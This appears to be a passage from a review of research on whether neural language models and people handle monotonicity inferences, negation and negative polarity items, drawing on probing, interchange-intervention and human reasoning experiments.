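A model such as BERT represents each word piece as a vector, a long list of numbers, and recomputes it at every layer using the vectors of the other pieces. The vector for "fruit" in "I did not eat any fruit for breakfast" can therefore contain information about "not".

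To test whether a model's internal vectors contain the direction of a context, researchers record a vector for each of many sentences, label it "upward" or "downward", and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector. If the probe also predicts the labels of new contexts, the vectors contain information that correlates with direction.

A probe with enough capacity could memorise which sentences have which label, so high accuracy alone isn't enough to show that the model encodes the property being probed. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task to detect this. Researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels, for example by giving every sentence of the form "I did not eat any ___ for breakfast" the same arbitrary label. Only memorisation helps with such labels, so a good probe should do well on the real task and badly on the control.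 The difference between the two accuracies is called the probe's selectivity.

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. Geiger and colleagues probed a BERT model they had fine-tuned on MoNLI's negated items. At each of BERT's 12 layers, they probed the vectors for the two swapped nouns and for a marker at the start of the input, which made 36 locations in all. The probes could predict which noun was more general at 34 of them. BERT's answer probably doesn't depend on all of these vectors, and the probes can't show which ones it does depend on.

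### NLI models before and after extra training

In *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences*, Rozanova and colleagues used a dataset called NLI-XY, made by filling phrases into contexts from MED and HELP. Each item has one label for the direction of the context and another for the relation between the two phrases, so they could probe for each separately. The training and test sets shared no contexts or phrase pairs. For each model, they trained 20 probes of varying complexity and reported the accuracy of the most selective one.

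| Model | Direction probe | Word relation probe | Correct answers on NLI-XY |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 59% | 84% | 59.0% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI and HELP | 84% | 76% | 80.7% |
| BART, MultiNLI | 70% | 64% | 60.6% |
| BART, MultiNLI and HELP | 73% | 70% | 79.3% |
| BERT, SNLI | 73% | 51% | 49.1% |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 73% | 51% | 44.8% |

Always choosing the most common label would score about 51% on direction and 40% on word relation. In the last column, a model that treated every context as upward would score about 60%, very close to the scores of RoBERTa and BART before training on HELP.

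The RoBERTa rows suggest that, before training on HELP, the model's vectors contained clear information about which phrase was more general but little about the direction of the context. Training on HELP appears to have added the missing information, and RoBERTa's answers improved.

The BART rows fit this explanation less well. BART's answers improved by almost 19 points, but its direction probe improved by only 3. Training on HELP may have mainly taught BART to use information it already had.

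RoBERTa may also have had more information than the 59% suggests. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) probed a different vector in the same model, the one its final layer uses to compute the answer. The direction probe scored 75% on this vector before training on HELP and 88% after. So a model can contain some information about direction and still answer as if every context were upward.

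The BERT rows are weak evidence about the effect of HELP, because the extra training apparently didn't work. BERT's accuracy on held-out HELP items rose only from 63.6% to 66.8%, while RoBERTa's rose from 36.7% to 97.6%.

### Do language models use direction to place "any" and "ever"?

In a 1979 dissertation, the linguist William Ladusaw proposed that NPIs such as "any" and "ever" are acceptable only in the scope of a downward entailing expression. If this is right, learning which contexts are downward entailing would help a model predict where NPIs occur.

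*Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (Jumelet, Denić and colleagues, 2021) tested this on small language models that read one word at a time and were trained only to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. The test sentences covered nine kinds of context, such as negation, conditionals and adverbs. Each sentence had two versions, one where an NPI is acceptable ("A lady rarely ever...") and one where it isn't ("A lady sometimes ever..."). The probe read the model's internal state just before the NPI.

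A probe trained on all nine kinds of context was 97% accurate. It could have reached that accuracy by learning a separate list of words for each kind, so Jumelet and colleagues also trained probes on eight kinds and tested them on the ninth. Accuracy on the held-out kind was above 90% for five of the nine, including negation and adverbs, but only 66% for superlatives.

Jumelet and colleagues then checked whether the models predict NPIs using the same information as the probe. To compute how likely each word is to come next, the model compares its internal state with a vector for each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary. The probe compares the same state with a vector of its own. If the model's prediction of "any" depends on the information that the probe uses, the vector for "any" should resemble the probe's. They ranked the whole vocabulary by this resemblance, and the median rank of 11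 NPIs was 9, where the best possible median is 6.

The probe might have detected only that an NPI was likely to come next. To rule this out, Jumelet and colleagues trained new models on text from which they had removed every sentence containing an NPI. The probe still scored 95%, so the models had learned the distinction from other evidence.

In another experiment, they removed NPIs from only one kind of context at a time. The new models had never seen an NPI in, say, a conditional, but in 65% to 89% of the sentence pairs, depending on the kind of context, they still gave the NPI a higher probability in the acceptable version. The original models did so in 72% to 93% of pairs. The new models had evidently generalised from the other eight kinds of context.

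This is good evidence that the models group these contexts together, but weaker evidence that they group them by direction of inference. Two of the nine kinds of context are questions, which aren't true or false and so don't entail anything in the ordinary sense, and another is "only", whose status is disputed. The models may have learned some other property that all these contexts share. Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the models have learned anything about the inferences themselves.

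### Swapping vectors between sentences

An interchange intervention tests whether a model uses the information in a vector. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts.

The hypothesis that Geiger and colleagues tested is that BERT follows this algorithm on MoNLI:

1. Find the relation between the two nouns, that is, whether the hypothesis has the more general or the more specific one.
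2. Check whether the sentence contains "not".
3. If it does, reverse the relation. The result determines the answer, which is "entailment" if the relation is now "more general" and "neutral" if it is "more specific".

The algorithm stores one intermediate result, the word relation from step 1. If BERT works the same way, some vector should store that relation, and replacing the vector should have the same effect as changing the relation.

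Suppose the first pair is "They are not planting trees" and "They are not planting elms". Elms are more specific than trees, and "not" reverses the direction of entailment, so the answer is "entailment". The second pair is "She is holding pugs" and "She is holding dogs". Dogs are more general than pugs and there is no "not", so the answer is also "entailment".

We run BERT on the first pair, but replace the vector being tested with the one from the second pair. If this vector stores the word relation, BERT should treat the hypothesis as having the more general noun. The first pair still contains "not", which reverses the effect of that relation, so the answer should change to "neutral". If the vector stores the final answer instead, the answer should stay the same, because both pairs have the same answer. The algorithm also predicts that a swap has no effect when both pairs have the same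 word relation.

Geiger and colleagues tried a random sample of swaps at each of the 36 locations, because testing every pair of items at all of them would have taken almost 300 million swaps. They chose the most promising location, the vector for the hypothesis noun at the third layer, and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for each ordered pair of MoNLI's 2,678 items.

They then searched for subsets of items in which every swap between two members had the predicted effect. The largest subsets they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 items. If swaps had changed the answers at random, the expected number of subsets with more than 20 items would have been less than one hundred-millionth.

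Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT "at least partially" embeds the algorithm. The largest subset makes up 3.7% of MoNLI, and the four together make up about 9%. The experiment doesn't show whether BERT follows the algorithm on the rest of MoNLI, because the search method wasn't guaranteed to find the largest subsets and BERT may store the relation in different places for different sentences.

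The subsets also warrant caution because Geiger and colleagues required each one to include both word relations but did not require it to include sentences both with and without "not". If every sentence in a subset contained "not", a model that always reversed the relation would pass.

The vector might also store the noun itself instead of a relation. The largest subset involves only 13 of MoNLI's 69 more specific nouns, so many of its words are probably related in meaning. Suppose the premise contains "not dogs" and the hypothesis "not poodles", and we copy in the vector for "animals" from another pair. If BERT then treats the hypothesis as "not animals", it will output "neutral", as the algorithm also predicts.

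### Removing information and editing sentences

Another way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is to delete it from a vector and see whether accuracy falls. In 2023, Rozanova and colleagues trained a linear probe for the direction of the context, removed the part of the vector that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the direction. They then passed the remaining vector to the model's final layer.

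For RoBERTa trained on HELP, removing direction, the word relation, or both changed accuracy on NLI-XY by less than 0.1 points. Removing the correct answer itself lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. The final layer has no other source for the answer, so the method must have left usable information behind, and the small changes therefore don't show that RoBERTa ignores direction or the word relation. Rozanova and colleagues think information remains because the vectors are very large and redundant, and the method removes only a small part of them.

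They also tried the opposite, keeping only the parts that the probes had selected. Accuracy rose quickly when they kept the parts for word relation, but when they kept the parts for direction, it rose hardly faster than with random parts. The models may have made little use of direction, or they may have combined it with word relation at an earlier layer, so that the final vector mainly needed to contain the answer.

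Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, avoided these problems by editing the sentences instead of the vectors. Theirs is the only study of monotonicity's causal effects in Abzianidze's survey. They either kept the context and replaced the two nouns, or kept the nouns and replaced the context, which could turn "You can't live without fruit" into "All fruit study English". Some edits were meant to change the correct answer and others were not.

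RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI changed its answer in 61% of cases where a new noun pair should have changed it, and in 34% of cases where it shouldn't have. After training on HELP, these figures improved to 75% and 28%. RoBERTa therefore made better use of word relations after HELP, even though the 2021 probe's accuracy at identifying those relations from its vectors had fallen from 84% to 76%.

Replacing the context had much less effect. Before training on HELP, RoBERTa was among the least sensitive of the eight models tested, changing its answer no more often when the new context reversed the direction of inference than when it didn't. After training on HELP, it was among the most sensitive. Another RoBERTa model, trained on four general inference datasets, was among the least sensitive, so more data alone doesn't explain the change.

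*Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that RoBERTa was following the upward rule, which also explains its errors on the test sets.

### How general language models process "not"

The models in these inference experiments had special training on NLI. Two studies from 2026 examine general-purpose language models, but both study negation rather than monotonicity.

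*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It compared the probabilities of two next words, one correct with "not" and the other correct without it. The models gave the correct word the higher probability in 92% to 97% of the sentences without negation, but in only 45% to 58% of those with it.

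Even so, adding "not" shifted the models' preference towards the correct word in 95% to 98% of cases, though often by too little to change which word they ranked higher. This measure is lenient because it counts any shift in the right direction, but it shows that "not" affected the models' predictions.

Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to later layers, which promote words that commonly occur with the negated one. When they blocked information from earlier words from reaching the last position in those layers, accuracy on the negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%. The last position therefore already contained some of the information needed for a correct answer, and the later layers overrode it.

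They also asked how the models reach a correct answer. A model could suppress words related to the negated concept or construct a representation of its opposite, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". In Llama-3.1-8B, they found signs of construction in more than 80% of examples and signs of suppression in more than 30%. Yoon and colleagues also found both effects but emphasized suppression more.

Completing "an animal that is not an amphibian" requires finding an alternative to amphibians, which is different from monotonicity reasoning, such as recognising that an animal that isn't an amphibian isn't a frog.

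### Matching events and comparing their polarities

Doan and colleagues use a task closer to inference, in which Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini must label a claim "true", "false" or "unknown" based on three assumptions. The sentences are simple, such as "Jack visited PlaceA" and "Jack did not visit PlaceA".

They propose that the models compute whether an assumption describes the same event as the claim, and whether the two have the same sentence polarity, meaning that both affirm the event or both deny it. If the events match, the claim is true when the polarities agree and false when they disagree. If no assumption describes the same event as the claim, the answer is "unknown".

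To test this, Doan and colleagues narrowed the swap from a whole vector to a small part of it, 64 dimensions. They trained a search for a part whose replacement has the effect that the hypothesis predicts, leaving the model itself unchanged, and then tested the result on new events.

Because the search accepts any part of the model that produces the right effect, it could find one that only stores the answer. Doan and colleagues ran controls to guard against this, such as copying the "match" signal from an example whose answer was "false" into one where the answer should become "true". The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted answer, using the lowest figure among the controls for each variable. The two positions are the last word piece of the claim and the point just before the model answers.

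| Variable | Phi-4 Mini, claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, claim | Qwen3-8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarities agree | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Events match | 88.4 | 68.9 | 90.7 | 62.9 |
| Polarity of the claim | 77.0 | 52.4 | 88.1 | 13.3 |
| Polarity of the assumption | 68.3 | 41.7 | 70.2 | 15.3 |

The separate polarities are easier to find at the end of the claim than at the answer, but the result of comparing them remains there. We would expect this if the models compare the polarities first and then need only the result.

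Doan and colleagues also changed both variables at once. They started with examples whose answer was "unknown", copied in a "match" signal from one source and an agreement signal from another, and checked whether the answer became "true" or "false" as predicted. This worked in 63% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the target answer. Changing only one variable worked in at most 12.5% of cases.

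Despite scores above 99%, the agreement signal may just be the model's decision between "true" and "false", as Doan and colleagues acknowledge. When the events match, the polarities agree exactly when the answer is true, so no control can separate the two.

A further test supports this doubt. Two sentences about different events can also agree or disagree in polarity, so Doan and colleagues copied the agreement signal from non-matching examples into matching ones. When the two examples had opposite values, the answer reversed in over 99% of cases, as predicted. When they had the same value, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in at most 13.5% of cases. So either the signal has a different meaning when the events don't match, or the models may not compare polarities at all in those cases.

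The same signals partly carried over to ordinary text from MultiNLI. Doan and colleagues selected 155 groups of four sentence pairs, in which the premise and the hypothesis each appear with and without negation. At the answer position, close to the final decision, copying an opposite agreement signal reversed the preference between "true" and "false" in 84.6% of cases for Phi-4 Mini and 91.4% for Qwen3-8B. At the end of the claim, when the models had just read both sentences, the figures were only 62.0% and 41.4%.

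### What a test of nested operators would have to show

None of this establishes that general language models compute the polarity of a position. Doan and colleagues say they don't model polarity marking, and they exclude quantified subjects. For example, "No one visited PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, but their hypothesis gives "unknown" because the subjects differ.

To show that a model combines the effects of several operators, as van Benthem's calculus does, an experiment would have to find a signal for an intermediate step. In "Every cook who is not a tall man ran", this would be the monotonicity direction of "tall man" within the relative clause, before "every" reverses it.

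A swap could test for such a signal. The two reversals cancel, so the sentence entails "Every cook who is not a man ran". Suppose we replace its signal for the inner direction with the one from "Some cook who is a tall man ran", where nothing reverses the direction. "Every" should still reverse the new direction, so the model should now reject the inference. If the signal instead stored the overall direction or the final answer, the model should still accept the inference, because the overall direction and the answer are the same in both examples.

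The same signal should also work with other operators, such as "without" and "few", and a "not" elsewhere in the sentence should make no difference. Above all, it should work at depths not used to find it. Otherwise the model may have learned a separate rule for each structure, as BERT seems to have done.

According to the 2023 study by Rozanova and colleagues, Geiger and others used swaps in 2021 to study the intermediate steps that determine a context's direction. Repeating such an experiment on a current general-purpose model would require sentences with double reversals that the model reliably gets right, because a swap can't show how a model computes a correct answer it doesn't give.

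## How people handle the same inferences

MED and MoNLI count an answer as wrong when it conflicts with the monotonicity calculus. If people make the same mistakes, a model's errors may come from the difficulty of the problem or from how people ordinarily talk, rather than a weakness specific to the model.

In experiments, people find a single downward step only slightly harder than an upward one. They do much worse when two quantifiers interact, and they reject some valid conclusions that would be odd to say.

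### Single steps

Much of the evidence comes from syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion built from "all", "some", "no" and "not all". Geurts (2003), in *Reasoning with quantifiers*, used a small logic based on monotonicity to try to explain why some syllogisms are harder than others. Each problem starts with 100 points and loses some for each step in its shortest proof, and the remainder is the predicted success rate.

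Sippel and Szymanik (2018), in *Monotonicity and the Complexity of Reasoning with Quantifiers*, revised the penalties for inference steps. An ordinary monotonicity step carries a penalty of 10 points whether it goes up or down, a step involving "not all" carries 30, and a step from "all" to "some" carries 60. For the 24 valid syllogisms, their predictions correlate at 0.96 with the success rates in an earlier meta-analysis. Their predictions were more than 10 points off for only 4 of the syllogisms, compared with 13 for Geurts's. But they chose the penalties by hand and concede that the choice may look "somewhat post hoc", so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of new data would be.

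People succeed 92% of the time on problems that take one upward step, such as "All poodles are dogs, some pets are poodles, so some pets are dogs". They succeed 87% of the time on problems that take one downward step, such as "No dogs are cats, all poodles are dogs, so no poodles are cats".

Ratings show a similar pattern. In *The influence of polarity items on inferential judgments*, Denić, Homer and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine hearing one sentence about aliens visiting Earth, then to fill in a bar to show how naturally they would conclude a second. In the first experiment, 66 people gave average ratings of 90% to valid upward inferences and 81% to valid downward ones, such as "No alien saw birds" to "No alien saw doves". Invalid inferences in the same contexts averaged about 30%. The researchers had excluded eight participants who didn't distinguish the two directions in the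 expected way, so these averages somewhat overstate how well people tell valid inferences from invalid ones.

People therefore show nothing comparable to BERT's 2.2% accuracy on MoNLI's items with "not". The tasks are close enough to compare here because both replace one noun with a more general or more specific one under a simple negation.

### Two quantifiers at once

In 2005, Geurts and Frans van der Slik tested sentences with two quantifiers. With words filled in, one of their problems might read: "Some teachers played against fewer than five students. All linguistics students were students. So some teachers played against fewer than five linguistics students." Participants judged whether the conclusion followed. Sippel and Szymanik give the success rates, in percent, for the 12 valid forms:

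| First quantifier | Second is "more than" | Second is "fewer than" |
|---|---|---|
| every | 91 | 71 |
| most | 91 | 62 |
| some | 87 | 60 |
| at least | 96 | 53 |
| no | 53 | 73 |
| at most | 38 | 36 |

In the first four rows, where the first quantifier is upward, success averages 91% with "more than" and about 62% with "fewer than", which puts the replaced noun in a downward position. In the last two rows, the first quantifier reverses the direction. "Fewer than" reverses it again, which returns the noun to an upward position, but success on these double reversals averages only about 55%. If only the final polarity mattered, they would be as easy as the problems with no reversal.

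Polarity can't be the whole explanation, though. "No" and "at most" are both downward monotone, but with "fewer than", the figure is 73% for "no" and 36% for "at most". "At most" seems to be hard for some other reason as well.

Denić and colleagues also found that people are unsure about double reversals, favoring the valid inference only slightly. "Every alien who did not see doves is hairy" entails the same sentence with "birds", because anyone who saw no birds saw no doves. Across two experiments with 163 people in total, participants gave sentences of this kind an average rating of 55% for the valid upward step and 41% for the invalid downward one.

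After training on HELP, BERT clearly tended toward the wrong answer on MED's doubly reversed items. People's ratings on a bar can't be put on the same scale as BERT's accuracy, but the two results suggest that a model that fails on double reversals is failing where people struggle too. The strict label is still correct in these cases, because people who reject the inference are making a mistake.

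### Effort without any inference

The drop from "more than" to "fewer than" in the table may occur because the reversal makes the inference harder or because "fewer than" is itself harder to understand. Psychologists have studied understanding separately from inference with verification tasks, in which people decide whether a sentence is true of a situation.

In *Representational complexity and pragmatics cause the monotonicity effect*, Schlotterbeck, Ramotowska and colleagues (2020) compared "more than half" with "fewer than half". In one experiment, 72 people read a sentence with made-up words, such as "More than half of the glerbs are fizzda", and then judged it against an exact percentage. They took 926 milliseconds on average for "more than half", with 97.7% accuracy, and 1,110 milliseconds for "fewer than half", with 92.3% accuracy. In the other experiment, 56 people judged sentences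 about pictures of coloured dots. They were again less accurate with "fewer than half", by about five percentage points, and slower by about a quarter of a second.

One explanation for the slowdown is that people evaluate "fewer than half" by checking "more than half" and then reversing the answer. Another, pragmatic explanation is that people generally prefer to describe a situation with the upward expression, so the downward one fits less well. Schlotterbeck and colleagues tested these explanations with a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. An extra step should add a fixed delay, while a poor fit should slow the gathering of evidence. They found both effects, but the fixed delay was only 34 milliseconds in the first experiment and 43 in the second. This was less than a fifth of the total difference, so an extra reversal step of this kind can't account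 for most of the slowdown.

"Few" differs from "many" in monotonicity, but it is also the negative member of the pair, as "small" is in "small" and "large". Agmon, Loewenstein and Grodzinsky (2019) separated these two properties in *Measuring the cognitive cost of downward monotonicity by controlling for negative polarity*, where "negative polarity" means being the negative member of such a pair and is unrelated to NPIs. They compared downward quantifiers with non-monotone expressions that contain a negative adjective. Both took longer to verify than their positive counterparts, but the extra time was greater for the downward quantifiers. Being negative therefore explains part of the difficulty, and downward monotonicity adds to it.

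The difficulty also seems to be specific to words. In *The processing of polar quantifiers, and numerosity perception* (2015), Deschamps, Agmon and colleagues found that a quantifier's polarity affected speed and errors, while using the symbol "<" instead of ">" made no difference. *The Domains of Monotonicity Processing* reports experiments in which the difficulty depended on how often the direction reversed within the part of the sentence relevant to NPIs, not on how many downward operators the sentence contained.

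These experiments measure the effort of understanding a sentence. A person who needs an extra fifth of a second for "fewer than half" may still draw every inference from it correctly. Language models have no direct counterpart to this delay, so we can't use the reaction times to predict how accurate the models will be.

### Do "any" and "ever" help?

NPIs occur mainly in downward contexts. David Dowty proposed in 1994 that one important reason languages have them is to mark where downward inferences are valid. If so, people should find these inferences easier when the premise contains an NPI.

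*The effect of negative polarity items on inference verification* (Szabolcsi, Bott and McElree, 2008) tested this and found no such benefit. In the first experiment, 28 students read short stories with a sentence like "Almost no campers have ever had a sunburn or caught a cold", then judged whether it would be reasonable to say that almost no campers have caught a cold. Some students saw the sentence with the NPI "ever" and some without it. They accepted 87% of the valid inferences either way, and any benefit from the NPI was probably no more than four percentage points.

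Two more experiments, with 32 and 48 students, measured reading times instead. The story continued with "Since almost no campers have caught a cold, the parents are happy", which takes the inference for granted. Students slowed down when the inference was invalid, so they were evidently checking it as they read. But an NPI in the earlier sentence also slowed them down.

Denić and colleagues looked for the effect in contexts where people are less certain, such as "Exactly 12 aliens saw birds", which supports neither upward nor downward inferences. Over four experiments, adding "any" before "birds" lowered the average rating for upward inferences from 45% to 40% and raised the average for downward inferences from 28% to 29%. "Any" had less influence in clearly downward contexts, possibly because people already rate those inferences about as high as they are willing to.

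That explanation doesn't fully account for the 2008 result. Only 5 of the 28 students had perfect scores on the valid inferences, and the other 23 scored about the same with an NPI (85%) as without one (84%). However, a benefit of a percentage point or two would be consistent with both studies. NPIs seem to have a small effect on judgements when people are unsure, much less than we would expect from Dowty's proposal.

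The 2008 experiment also shows where people make mistakes. When "almost every camper" replaces "almost no campers", it no longer follows that almost every camper has caught a cold. The students accepted 42% of these invalid inferences when there was no NPI. They rejected 95% of the invalid conclusions in simpler filler problems, so they weren't just agreeing with everything.

MED contains very similar sentences about campers, so we can compare people and a model on nearly the same material. BERT got most of MED's downward pairs with "or" right but almost none of the upward ones. The students also did much better on the downward inferences, though they were far more accurate than BERT on the upward ones. The comparison is inexact because "reasonable to say" is a looser question than "does it follow", and because MED's upward pairs also include steps that add an "or" phrase, which the students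 never saw.

### A dog, or a dog or a cat

"I saw a dog" entails "I saw a dog or a cat", since the second sentence must be true if the first is. But people are reluctant to draw this inference.

With "or", the downward inference can be easier than the upward one, because "or" usually suggests that the speaker doesn't know which alternative is true. If "I saw a dog" is true, so is "I saw a dog or a cat", but the second sentence is misleading because it suggests that the speaker doesn't know which animal it was. "I didn't see a dog" follows naturally from "I didn't see a dog or a cat" because the conclusion doesn't suggest any uncertainty.

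"Some" causes similar trouble, because it suggests "not all". Haida, Crnič and Grodzinsky note in *Linguistic barriers to logical reasoning* that earlier research identified such suggestions as a major source of errors in reasoning experiments. In the syllogism data, when told that all poodles are dogs and all dogs are animals, 90% of people conclude that all poodles are animals, but only 5% conclude that some are. The second conclusion also follows if there are poodles. Sippel and Szymanik suspect that people would accept such a conclusion if someone else offered it, but are reluctant to draw it themselves. They also cite a study in which adults rejected 84% of statements that were true but less informative than they could have been.

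A model trained on human labels or human conversation can be expected to answer as people do. Given "I saw a dog", it may label "I saw a dog or a cat" as not following. A strict test counts this as an error, but the answer may only reflect the everyday sense of "follows". Asking whether the first sentence could be true while the second is false would make the strict reading much clearer.

This excuse doesn't apply to simple replacements under "not", which people accept readily. The fairest evaluation would report separate scores for pairs where usage and logic agree and pairs where they conflict.

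### Which quantifiers are easy to learn

Monotonicity also matters for learning what a quantifier means. In 1981, Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed that in every language, the simple determiners are monotone or equivalent to monotone ones joined by "and". "Exactly three" fits this rule because it means "at least three and at most three". If they are right, no language has a single word for "an even number of". One possible reason is that such meanings are harder to learn.

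Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik tested this idea on small neural networks in 2019. A network received a description of a situation and a label for an unknown quantifier, and had to predict whether the quantifier was true there. The networks eventually learned every quantifier, but they learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" reliably faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", which is non-monotone.

Later work treated monotonicity as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no property. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe the measure in two steps. The first step is to find the closest upward monotone quantifier that is true whenever the original is, which for "between 3 and 5" is "at least 3". The second is to calculate how much of the uncertainty about the original disappears once we know whether the upward monotone one is true.

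As a simplified example, suppose the number of dogs that barked is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 7. "Between 3 and 5 dogs barked" is then true in three of eight cases, so there are 0.95 bits of uncertainty about whether it is true. If "at least 3" is false, "between 3 and 5" is also false, and no uncertainty remains. If "at least 3" is true, which happens in five of eight cases, "between 3 and 5" has a probability of 3/5, which leaves 0.97 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.61 bits, so knowing whether "at least 3" is true removes 0.35 of the original 0.95 bits, a degree of about 0.36.

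"At least 4" is upward monotone, so it has degree 1. For "at least 6 or at most 2", the closest upward quantifier is true in every case, including 0, so it removes no uncertainty and the degree is 0. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik give "an even number of" a degree of 0.001. They also list 0.7517 for "some", but "some" is upward monotone and should have degree 1, so that figure must be a mistake or follow a different convention.

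In 2025, Christopher Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld trained networks on many generated quantifiers and found that the more monotone ones were easier to learn. The order of difficulty was largely the same for LSTMs and for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, so it probably doesn't depend on one network design. Ease of learning predicted a quantifier's degree of monotonicity much better than the length of its shortest logical definition did. People seem to show the same preference. In a 2026 study by Sonia Ramotowska, Leendert van Maanen and Szymanik, adults learning an invented quantifier were also sensitive to monotonicity.

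Like the language models that had to learn "less than half" from examples, these networks only matched a quantifier to a situation. Inferring "at most 3 poodles barked" from "at most 3 dogs barked" also requires working out how the two sets of barking animals relate. The experiments compare monotone quantifiers with non-monotone ones rather than upward with downward. "At most 3", a downward quantifier, was among the easier ones to learn, so these results give no reason to expect downward inferences to be harder than upward ones.
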